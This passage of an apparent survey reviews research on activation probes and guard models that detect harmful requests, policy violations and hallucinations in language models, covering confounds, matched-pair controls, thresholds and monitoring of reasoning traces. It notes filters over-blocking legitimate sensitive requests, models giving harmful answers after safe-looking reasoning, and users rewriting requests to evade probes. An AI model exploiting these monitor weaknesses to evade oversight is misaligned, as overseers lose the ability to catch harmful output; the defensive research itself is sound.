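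A general harm probe measures mostly the component that harm categories share, and some categories may have less of it. Suppose that in each of two categories, the means of the harmful and harmless texts are three standard deviations apart along the category's own direction, with the same spread in every direction. A probe dedicated to either category would have an AUROC of 0.98. If the general probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first category's direction and 0.5 with the second's, its separation is 2.7 standard deviations in the first category and 1.5 in the second, which gives AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.86.

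Models may represent privacy violations, but in a different direction from risk in general. Maruyama and Pace found that the privacy direction was far from the general one, but after they changed the vocabulary, privacy was one of the first categories that a dedicated direction detected well. If so, a developer whose general probe misses privacy violations could train a separate probe for them before concluding that the model doesn't represent them.

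### What could explain the differences

Distinctive vocabulary is the explanation that has been tested most directly. In the experiment on Olmo checkpoints, the harm directions had an AUROC of 0.9 or more close to the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Different words produce different activations even in an untrained model, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts by their words alone. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. On the rewritten prompts, AUROC fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 at early checkpoints, but it rose during training and was high in the final models.

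For comparison, a direction for the truth of statements about cities started much lower and rose gradually, as one would expect if true and false statements use similar words.

Vocabulary can inflate a category's score, and the errors on self-harm posts fit this explanation. In the Olmo experiment, however, vocabulary hid differences between harm categories. With the original wording, all seven categories scored near the maximum at every checkpoint. Differences appeared only after the prompts were reworded, when scores for violence and privacy recovered sooner than the others. The rewording may also have introduced new cues, because the language model received separate instructions for rewording harmful and harmless prompts.

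Han and colleagues propose that probes do worst on some categories because the pretraining data covers them poorly, but none of these papers tests this. The explanation may be wrong, since religion and personal finance are common subjects on the web. Text that treats promoting a religion as harmful may be much rarer, but that doesn't make the topic itself rare. Olmo's training data is public, so a researcher could count the documents on each topic and check whether probes do worse on the rarer ones. The checkpoints alone can't answer the question, because later checkpoints have been trained on more text about every topic.

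Disputed labels may also explain some of the misses. The SafeSwitch probes missed a request for a sign about the wonders of Shinto, a Japanese religion. SORRY-Bench labels this request unsafe, but many readers would disagree. Whether financial advice is harmful can similarly depend on a policy, or on facts about the user that aren't in the conversation. Environmental crime is harder to explain this way, since few people would dispute that illegal dumping is harmful.

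Incorrect labels limit the score even a perfect detector can reach. If 10% of the labels in each of two equally large classes are wrong at random, a detector that always identifies the true class has an AUROC of 0.90. Label errors alone could explain the AUROC of 0.817 on X-Sensitive only if about 18% of the labels were wrong. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap between their datasets to labelling quality and the kinds of post in each, but they didn't relabel the posts to separate the two causes.

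The closest thing to a test of disputed labels uses a guard model instead of a probe. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, controversial or unsafe. The *SingProbe Technical Report* scores the same predictions twice, counting controversial texts first as safe and then as unsafe. For the eight-billion-parameter version, counting them as unsafe raised F1 from 0.695 to 0.830 on ExpGuardTest but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.680 on OpenAI Moderation. Some datasets evidently count borderline requests as harmful and others don't, so a probe trained on one could lose accuracy on another.

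Category size does not seem to explain these results well. SORRY-Bench has the same number of requests in every category, so the weakest categories were no smaller than the rest. Khatri and colleagues got better results on the smaller dataset, with F1 16 points higher on WildJailbreak, which provided about 100,000 prompts, than on BeaverTails, which provided about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs. Size could still matter where a moderator has only a few dozen examples of a rare harm. Testing this would mean training probes on increasing numbers of examples from the same category, and none of these papers reports such a test for separate harm categories.

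Finally, a probe may do badly when the model doesn't treat the content as harmful. The link between compliance and difficulty in SafeSwitch is consistent with this, but the formula for combining the two probes could produce the same link. Compliance is also a poor measure of whether a model recognizes harmful content. In the earlier tests of first-token probabilities, the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B answered most harmful requests, even though its output distribution for them differed from its distribution for harmless ones.

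Removing the weights for harmful answers made models refuse harmless questions about financial advice more often. Orgad and colleagues interpret this as a side effect on topics close to those that the model has learned to refuse. The evidence is slight, but if financial advice is close to those topics, harmful and harmless requests about it may also have similar activations, which would make the category hard for a probe. A direct test would be to ask the model whether each request is harmful, compare its answers with the probe's errors in each category, and measure compliance separately.

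### Which layer to probe

The best layer differs between studies. For SafeSwitch, later layers gave better predictions, and probes on the last few layers had an F1 above 85% before the model wrote anything. On X-Sensitive, the self-harm probe worked best at the final layer in all four models. But when Shah and colleagues tested attention-output probes on harmful prompts from HarmBench, the probes did best in the middle layers. Probes near the beginning and end of the model classified too many harmful prompts as safe.

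These results may differ because the first two studies tested probes on data from the same source as the training data, while Shah and colleagues used a new source. Late layers may retain more of the details that separate the two classes in one dataset and fewer of the features that carry over to another. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and token positions, but it is a reason to choose a layer using data from a second source.

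A developer can't train a probe at one layer and expect it to work at a distant one. In the self-harm study, the directions at neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities between 0.76 and 0.92, but the average between the first and last thirds of the model was only 0.14 to 0.38. The model keeps representing self-harm across its layers, but the direction changes.

The training method matters more in some models than in others. Gemma-3-4B's trained probe had the highest AUROC on X-Sensitive, 0.817, but the averages of the model's two classes were only 0.71 standard deviations apart. If the two classes form bell curves of equal width, a detector that uses only the difference between the averages has an AUROC of about 0.69. In Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were 1.26 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, almost the same as its trained probe's. Espinosa-Anke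 and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma's signal is spread over many dimensions, so a trained probe can combine weak evidence that the difference of averages misses.

Probing several layers instead of one mainly improves hallucination detection. When SingProbe used only the final layer, its AUROC was 0.965 for unsafe responses and 0.775 for hallucination. With three layers, these rose to 0.968 and 0.796. Using eight layers raised the hallucination AUROC only slightly further, to 0.799.

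### Which token to probe

The best token position depends on whether the label describes the request or the answer. The SafeSwitch probe for compliance worked better after the model began its answer, because the first tokens often show whether the model is refusing. The probe for harmful requests worked much worse at that point, because each new token moved the activation further from the request. SafeSwitch therefore scores the request before the answer begins and compliance three tokens later.

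Position matters even more in reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) uses activations over the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. Its probes are small neural networks that combine activations from several of the model's layers. With max-pooling, they take the highest value of each learned feature across all the tokens, then classify the result.

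Across seven models and four kinds of training data, max-pooling had an average AUROC of 0.925, average pooling 0.913 and the last token 0.720. The last token did worse than both pooling methods in all 28 combinations. The gap varied with the training data, as these averages over the seven models show.

| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled text inside a question about whether it is harmful | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
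| The same template, with only the response | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Labelled text as ordinary messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its final answer | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

The gap between max-pooling and the last token is 0.345 in the second row but only 0.105 in the fourth. In the first three rows, the probe was trained on the last token of a template or message, then used to score the last token of a reasoning trace. The large difference between these positions probably explains much of the poor result. A developer who can train on the model's own traces loses less by using the last token, although pooling is still better.

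The score at the last token is also unstable. Scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so an alarm could depend on where the reasoning stopped. Pooling reduces this problem and also helps when the model considers a harmful plan in the middle of a long trace but finishes with a neutral sentence.

When a detector scores text as the model writes it, the training labels matter as much as the pooling rule. On responses marked with the point where unsafe content began, SingProbe compared two ways to train the same architecture. Weighting every token in a response equally gave a token-level AUROC of 0.923, while the weighted loss of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described earlier, gave 0.948.

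A probe may give some warning before the harmful text begins. Ant Group's researchers took 500 conversations in which the response was still safe, recorded SingProbe's score, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. However, 350 of the conversations came from examples that had originally turned unsafe and 150 from safe ones, so the score may have reflected the harmful request as much as where the response was heading.

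Monitors have the most difficulty when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found mismatches between the reasoning and the answer in 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. In tests on only such cases, the pooled probe detected roughly 40% with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. A second classifier, which used the whole sequence of probe scores, including its trend and volatility, detected about as many.

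## Control experiments on what a harm probe reads

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without detecting harm. The two classes in a benchmark often come from different collections, which also differ in topic, wording and format, and the probe can learn to use any difference that predicts the label. All 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench end with a full stop, while only about one in 1,000 of Alpaca's harmless instructions has any final punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that checking for final punctuation separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99, and therefore removed it before fitting any probe.

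Removing one cue leaves any others that nobody has noticed. Control experiments address this problem by changing one property of the prompts, such as the harmful content, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. If a probe detects harm, its score should change when the harm changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

### Replacing the harmful words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the final-layer activation of a prompt's last token. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the same data. This classifier counts words and short phrases and compares how typical they are of each class. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

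Counting words is therefore enough to do well on these benchmarks, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe detects harm. This doesn't show that the probes count words, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

To find out what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the test prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A harm detector should classify the new prompts as harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful, depending on the model and datasets. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their sentence patterns, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

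| Model | Original source | Flagged with harmful words replaced | Flagged after paraphrasing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns (how harmful requests are phrased) rather than harm. The first column of results supports this. The second column is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, phrasing would explain almost all of the results, but if they had kept flagging them, the probes would have been detecting both phrasing and harm.

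The replacement also produced some odd text. GPT-4o was instructed to choose words that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a substitute for "launder money". More importantly, the harmless training prompts came from general instruction collections, so few were phrased like attacks, and nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on phrasing. The experiment therefore shows what information these probes used, but the activations may contain more.

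Alarming words had a similar effect. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. A small neural network trained on Gemma's activations, though more flexible than a linear probe, did about as badly on the prompts with replaced words. Even probes on the first layer, where activations contain little beyond the words themselves, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data.

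### Separating two harmless collections

A more direct way to test whether a probe detects dataset style is to give it two harmless datasets. A probe that detects only harm should have an AUROC of about 0.5, because neither dataset contains any. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran this test on two probes in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model.

| Probe | AUROC, harmful against harmless | AUROC, two harmless collections |
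|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe distinguished the harmless collections from each other better than it detected harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better. Its result of 0.933 is fairly convincing because the harmful and harmless prompts came from the same benchmark, which pairs them by topic. But when prompts from the two harmless collections were compared, it scored those from one collection higher 79% of the time. A developer who took harmful prompts from one of these sources and harmless prompts from the other could therefore get a high AUROC from the difference in source alone.

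Probes that score equally well may also measure different things. On four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one probe to the maximum activation over all the tokens and another to the last token of the formatted prompt. Both averaged an AUROC of about 0.99, but their directions were about 73° apart (90° would mean they had nothing in common). A high AUROC therefore doesn't identify a single direction as the model's representation of harm.

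### Asking the same model directly

Probes that have learned the style of one dataset should do badly on another. Wang and colleagues trained each probe to distinguish Alpaca's harmless instructions from one of two collections of harmful questions, then applied it unchanged to three new datasets. Across seven models, the probes flagged 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the ordinary instructions in Dolly.

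In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench prompts. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the harmless prompts were more likely to get the scores most indicative of harm. The probes had probably learned to distinguish questions from instructions, since AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, mostly contain instructions.

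Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. The models could therefore recognise the harmful requests, and the probes failed on these datasets because they had learned to detect something else from their training data.

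The gap is weaker evidence about the activations that the probes read, because a model asked to classify a prompt also processes the question and may work out the answer only then. The earlier activation could contain the information needed for the judgement without containing the judgement itself. The comparison also covers only the original datasets, so it doesn't show whether the models would have correctly classified the prompts with replaced words, where the probes had raised many false alarms.

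If the question itself helps, adding it before probing should improve detection. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this by appending a short text to each request and probing that text's last token. The system then discards the text, so it doesn't affect the reply. They trained each probe on 12 of 13 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

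| Text added after the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the request as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a classification helped on Llama and Gemma, while Qwen's probe was already close to the maximum. Asking for a label of A or B, with no stated meaning for either, worked almost as well as asking about malice. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. Naming malice as the criterion helped further only at strict false-positive rates.

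So the improvement probably doesn't come from making the model judge harm on request. It is also small compared with the failures Wang and colleagues found, although the two studies used different measures. But Llama's AUROC on HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91, so the method can be worthwhile where a probe is weak.

### Matched requests on the same topic

Replacing words in the prompts removed the harm but left some strange sentences. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) instead used pairs of natural requests with the same topic and a similar form, where only one asks for harmful help. For example, a security analyst might ask how to examine a piece of malware during an authorised investigation, while an attacker might ask how to adapt it for use.

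Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The main test set has 70 pairs. Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, using Llorente-Saguer's method with small changes. He set the thresholds to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts. The probes separated the remaining AdvBench prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. The next table gives the results for the matched pairs with the same probes and thresholds.

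| Model | AUROC | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 82.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 92.9% |

The probe on Llama blocked all 70 harmful requests, but it also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones, so it was in effect detecting the topic. In most pairs, the harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner (last column), so the scores retained some information about harm.

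A probe can score the harmful request higher in every pair and still have no threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about lock-picking score 5 and 4. A threshold of 8.5 misses the harmful request about lock-picking, while a threshold of 4.5 blocks the harmless request about malware. The AUROC across all four requests is only 0.75 because the topic changes the score more than the harm does.

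Choosing a new threshold from other matched pairs therefore didn't solve the problem. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwarz also tried logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations, but this mostly replaced false alarms with misses. At their own thresholds, these classifiers blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

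Changing the training data helped much more. In the three models tested, classifiers trained on the activations and labels of some matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the pairs left out. The average of their miss and false-alarm rates was 4% to 11%. Without retraining, they had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations contained the distinction, but the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca didn't use it.

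A text classifier that Schwarz trained on weighted word counts from matched pairs also recovered most of the distinction, with an AUROC of 0.955, and activations had no significant advantage over text features. The requests in a pair evidently still differ in recognisable ways, perhaps because the harmless ones tend to mention analysis or prevention. The good result after matched training therefore shows that the distinction can be learned, but not that the probe had to understand the request.

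The best evidence for the activations comes from training both kinds of classifier only on AdvBench and Alpaca, then testing them on the 70 pairs. The two text classifiers had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567, not much better than guessing, while the activation probes had AUROCs of 0.701 to 0.860. Activations preserved more of the distinction between harmful and harmless text when the wording changed, though not enough for a usable filter.

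Training on all the relevant pairs may not be necessary. Schwarz fitted another set of probes to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and adjusted them for how the activations normally vary. Without any training on matched pairs, these probes had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. The broader data, the adjustment and the token pooling all changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped.

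The pairs are also an imperfect test because no second person labelled them, and an automated judge rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of pairs. The judge did agree with 94% of the individual labels, and leaving out the disputed pairs barely changed the results.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

An easier control is to put alarming words in both classes and compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. Tsatsos did this with XSTest, training on some types of prompt and testing on others. Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters. The probes scored higher in every test split, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, so on these prompts they were detecting more than vocabulary.

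For some models, most of this advantage disappeared on other prompts. Tsatsos applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The text classifier's AUROC there was 0.640.

| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Lead over the text on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
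| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were clearly detecting something related to risk. But a filter that blocks about a third of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects would frustrate nurses, security staff and others who work with those subjects. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may reflect debatable labels.

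XSTest alone can mislead in either direction. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged up to 80% of its harmless prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2%. But Schwarz's probes also blocked most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, so their low rate on XSTest doesn't show that they could tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. The text classifiers trained on the same data flagged only 0.8% and 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so passing this test didn't require understanding harm. XSTest's short questions may simply look unlike the instructions in AdvBench.

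### Changing the rule instead of the request

Whether a request is allowed can also depend on a rule. For example, if a company must delete personal data within 90 days, keeping it for 400 days breaks the rule. If an experimenter swaps in an unrelated rule without changing the case, a detector that applies the rule should change its classification.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted the rule, shuffled it or swapped it for another. The verdicts hardly changed, and the accuracy of every probe and guard model they tested stayed the same. Some of the guards never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does, and it identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but it rarely changed its verdict when a permissive clause replaced that one, which shows that a detector can locate the right rule without applying it.

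In most datasets the case alone almost determines the label, so a detector can score well without using the rule. Sadhu and colleagues built a test that combines two rules with two cases, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the label. Step-by-step reasoning passed the test, but no probe or guard that gives an immediate verdict did. The difficulty is the same as in the earlier example of Ana's and Ben's medical records, where a weighted sum could not detect whether the requester and the record matched.

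The study also found that in four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a classifier that counted words and ignored the rule still had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. The descriptions in one benchmark even stated the outcome, such as the fine a company had paid. Deleting those statements reduced the probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description also revealed the answer.

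When Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on ten compliance and safety datasets and tested it on an eleventh, its AUROC averaged 0.728, the same as a word-count classifier's. The two methods differed widely on individual datasets. On the compliance benchmark with its stated outcomes removed, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word-count classifier 0.865. Each dataset therefore needs its own text baseline, because an average can make the two methods look interchangeable.

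### Thresholds on new data

A probe that ranks prompts well can still misclassify them when its threshold was set on different data. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of their middle-layer probe to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. The same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. A service that set its threshold on everyday chats could therefore block many more legitimate requests about medicine, crime or security than it expected.

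The same thing can happen when the model changes instead of the prompts. Tsatsos applied the base-model probes to reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained from the same base models. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by no more than 0.042, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. But the default threshold became much less suitable, with the probes flagging 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%.

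As described earlier, two probes with nearly the same AUROC can differ noticeably in the share of harmful prompts they catch at a 1% false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer found a much larger difference when a probe fitted to the base version of Gemma-3-1B was applied to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was still 0.922, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted to the instruction-tuned version. People can also rewrite harmful requests to evade a probe, so results on fixed test sets may overstate how many it catches in use.

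A few labelled examples from the new setting can sometimes correct the threshold. Sadhu and colleagues report that the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on compliance cases but an F1 of 0.158 at its built-in threshold. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804. This worked because the guard already ranked the cases well. On Schwarz's matched pairs, the harmful and harmless scores overlapped, so the probes needed different training data as well as a new threshold.

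## When the deciding fact is missing from the model

Better training data helps a probe use the information in a model's activations, but some outputs are harmful because of a fact that the activations may not contain. For example, a model might write a phone number beside somebody's name, state that a mayor took bribes, or give the adult dose of a drug.

When a model outputs a phone number it memorised, its activations may differ from when it makes up ten plausible digits. A probe could learn this difference from labelled examples. But a made-up number can belong to somebody by chance, and only a phone company's records would show that.

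The accusation against the mayor is defamatory only if it is false. A probe can detect that the sentence accuses a named person of a crime, and perhaps that the training data linked the mayor to bribery. That link could come from a court verdict or from a false rumour that hundreds of websites copied.

If a regulator halves the correct dose of a drug after a developer trains a model, the model's activations will still reflect a familiar drug and a well-established number. A probe trained to tell correct doses from incorrect ones would probably score the old dose as correct, which was the right score before the change.

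### Three states of the model

These cases differ in what the model has stored about the deciding fact. In the table, "belief" means an association in the weights that the model's answers consistently reflect, whether or not the association is true.

| State of the model | What a probe could detect | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the fact | The fact, if the activation represents it in a linear form | Low if the model states the fact, uninformative if it refuses |
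| It lacks the fact, and its activations register the gap | That the subject is unfamiliar | Often high, but low where a made-up answer is easy to write |
| It holds a false belief | The belief, which looks like a fact | Usually low |

A probe can help when the model has learned the relevant fact or when its activations show that the fact is missing. If the model has learned something false, its activations and output entropy may show no sign of the error. Suppose a regulator changes a drug's recommended dose after the model is trained, the prompt doesn't mention the change, and the model confidently gives the old dose. The activations and entropy would be the same if the dose had never changed and the answer were correct. Any detector that relies only on the model's weights and the text would therefore give the same result in both cases.

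A probe might still learn which kinds of fact tend to change. Suppose a model states the recommended doses of 1,000 drugs, all correct at the time of training, and regulators later revise 20 of them. If 100 of the drugs are new and account for 10 of the revisions, a probe that flags every new drug catches half of the outdated doses, but 90 of its 100 alarms are false. The probe detects that a drug is new, which makes an error more likely but doesn't show that one has occurred.

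Some false beliefs are easier to detect. A model trained on both a popular myth and its correction may repeat the myth because it was more common in the training data. Its weights also hold the correct fact, so a probe may find it. The limit applies in full only when the correct fact is absent from both the weights and the conversation.

### Facts the model holds but withholds

When a model refuses to answer, its output doesn't show what it has stored about the subject. Output entropy doesn't reveal this either, because a stock refusal has low entropy whatever the subject. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether a probe can still read the stored information. They used known jailbreak methods to get three chat models to give numbers that such models often refuse to give, like the average IQ of a country's population.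 They then gave the models a harmless sentence that only named the country, and trained a linear probe to predict the earlier answer from the activation at the last token.

For average IQ, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' answers at more than 0.8. For questions about occupations, most correlations in Gemma-2-9B were around 0.7. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the held-out data. Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked on the chat versions too, which suggests that instruction training had suppressed the answers without removing the associations behind them.

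The labels in this experiment were the models' own answers. Shrivastava and Holtzman stress that they have no true values for these quantities, some of which nobody can measure reliably. A high correlation therefore shows that the probe can recover the answer the model would give, but not that the answer is true. In the mayor's case, a similar probe might show that the model associates him with corruption even when it refuses to discuss him, but the association could still come from the rumour. The probes also did much worse on political figures and invented names than on countries and occupations. The model may have no stored information about an invented name.

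Associations that a model refuses to state may still affect its other outputs, and a moderator who saw only the refusals would miss this effect. When the researchers had the models compare pairs of occupations, the rankings implied by the comparisons correlated above 0.7 with the probe's rankings for average IQ and for the share of women.

### When the activations register a gap

Activations can also show that a question has no answer. In an unreviewed experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions distinguished the two no better than guessing.

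The abstention rates are uncertain because a small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and a person checked only 15 of its decisions. The probe's score is also easy to misread, because the probe may have learned to recognise types of question. The unanswerable questions asked for predictions, opinions and other things nobody could know, while the answerable ones came from ordinary question collections. The probe might fail to flag a question that has a definite answer the model never learned, such as who owns a phone number.

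Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tried to predict whether a model would abstain from answering. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt and let each probe withhold its prediction when it was unsure. On the same set of questions, the probe made predictions for 44% and was right on over 90% of those. This accuracy measures how well the probe predicts the model's behavior, not whether the model should have answered. If the model is about to invent an answer to an unanswerable question, a probe that predicts it will answer is counted as correct.

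Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing for a gap in one model's knowledge in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. They gave Llama-2-7B news headlines from 2020, which its training data probably covered, and from 2024, after its release. A small nonlinear classifier on the activations distinguished the two groups with 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the groups by length and general meaning, but headlines from 2024 can still name people and events that were absent from earlier news. A question about a drug whose recommended dose has changed contains no such clue, because the drug's name and the question are the same before and after the revision.

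Ji and colleagues also predicted whether Llama 2 would invent content in 15 kinds of task, with an average accuracy of 84%. For question answering, Llama 2's own activations predicted its errors with 82.6% accuracy, and those of a different model, Mistral-7B, did so with 81.0%. So most of the signal was also present in another model's activations, probably because both models' activations reflected which questions were hard. The classifier also did poorly on new tasks. After training on translation, its accuracy on question answering was only 37.5%.

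### Confident errors

Ashok and May's probes predicted which option Llama-3.1-8B would choose on multiple-choice questions with up to 88% accuracy, depending on the dataset, but did little better than guessing at whether the choice would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that linear probes struggle with any property that the model could not identify without outside knowledge. This fits the argument about false beliefs: if the activations indicate that the model will choose option B, a probe can detect that whether B is right or wrong.

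This explanation is still a hypothesis. The model wrote out its reasoning before it chose, so some errors may have arisen after the activation that the probe read. The model's choice was also more likely to be wrong when a probe mispredicted it, so wrong answers were somewhat less predictable. In the earlier comparisons on trivia and invented facts, probes predicted errors well above chance. A model that has never encountered a person's name may be in a recognisably different state from one that has confused two familiar drugs.

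Entropy also misses some confident errors. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions with known answers and 100 that invited fabrication, such as ones about nonexistent people and fictional diseases. High entropy predicted fabrication moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.757 across the models, but they warn that models can also fabricate with low entropy.

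For citations, the signal reversed, and invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest this is because a model can easily write something in the form of a citation, while a real reference requires exact details that the model may have only partly memorized. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore tend to flag the real references.

A probe may be able to detect an invented citation even when the output's entropy is low. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers detected unsupported names, dates and citations much better than semantic entropy did. But an outdated dose leaves no such signal in the activations, because the model is recalling a real number that used to be correct.

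When asked how confident they were, the models tended to report more confidence in wrong answers than in accurate ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for identifying accurate answers. Their stated confidence was highest on questions about plausible but made-up things, such as a medical syndrome with an invented name. These AUROCs probably depend on how many such questions the test contains.

Mason and Anand also prove a limit on honest answers. Suppose a user asks what a named researcher's 2021 study concluded. The model should state the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model whose output depends only on the question has the same output probabilities in both cases. It can't state the conclusion with a probability of 0.9 in one case and decline with a probability of 0.9 in the other, because the probabilities of these two different responses would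 add up to 1.8.

If the question and the weights are the same in both cases, the entropy is too, so this particular proof also applies to entropy, which the paper presents as a way around the limits of reading text alone. In practice, a real study usually leaves traces in the training data that an imaginary one doesn't, and entropy or a probe may detect these. The proof is therefore most relevant to facts that changed after training. Mason and Anand accordingly list access to an outside record as one of the requirements for an honest system.

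### Descriptions that add their own facts

Tools that describe activations in words, like the one Torrielli and colleagues studied, seem more flexible than a probe. With some of them, a moderator could ask a second language model what the first model has stored about a phone number. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers come from the activations.

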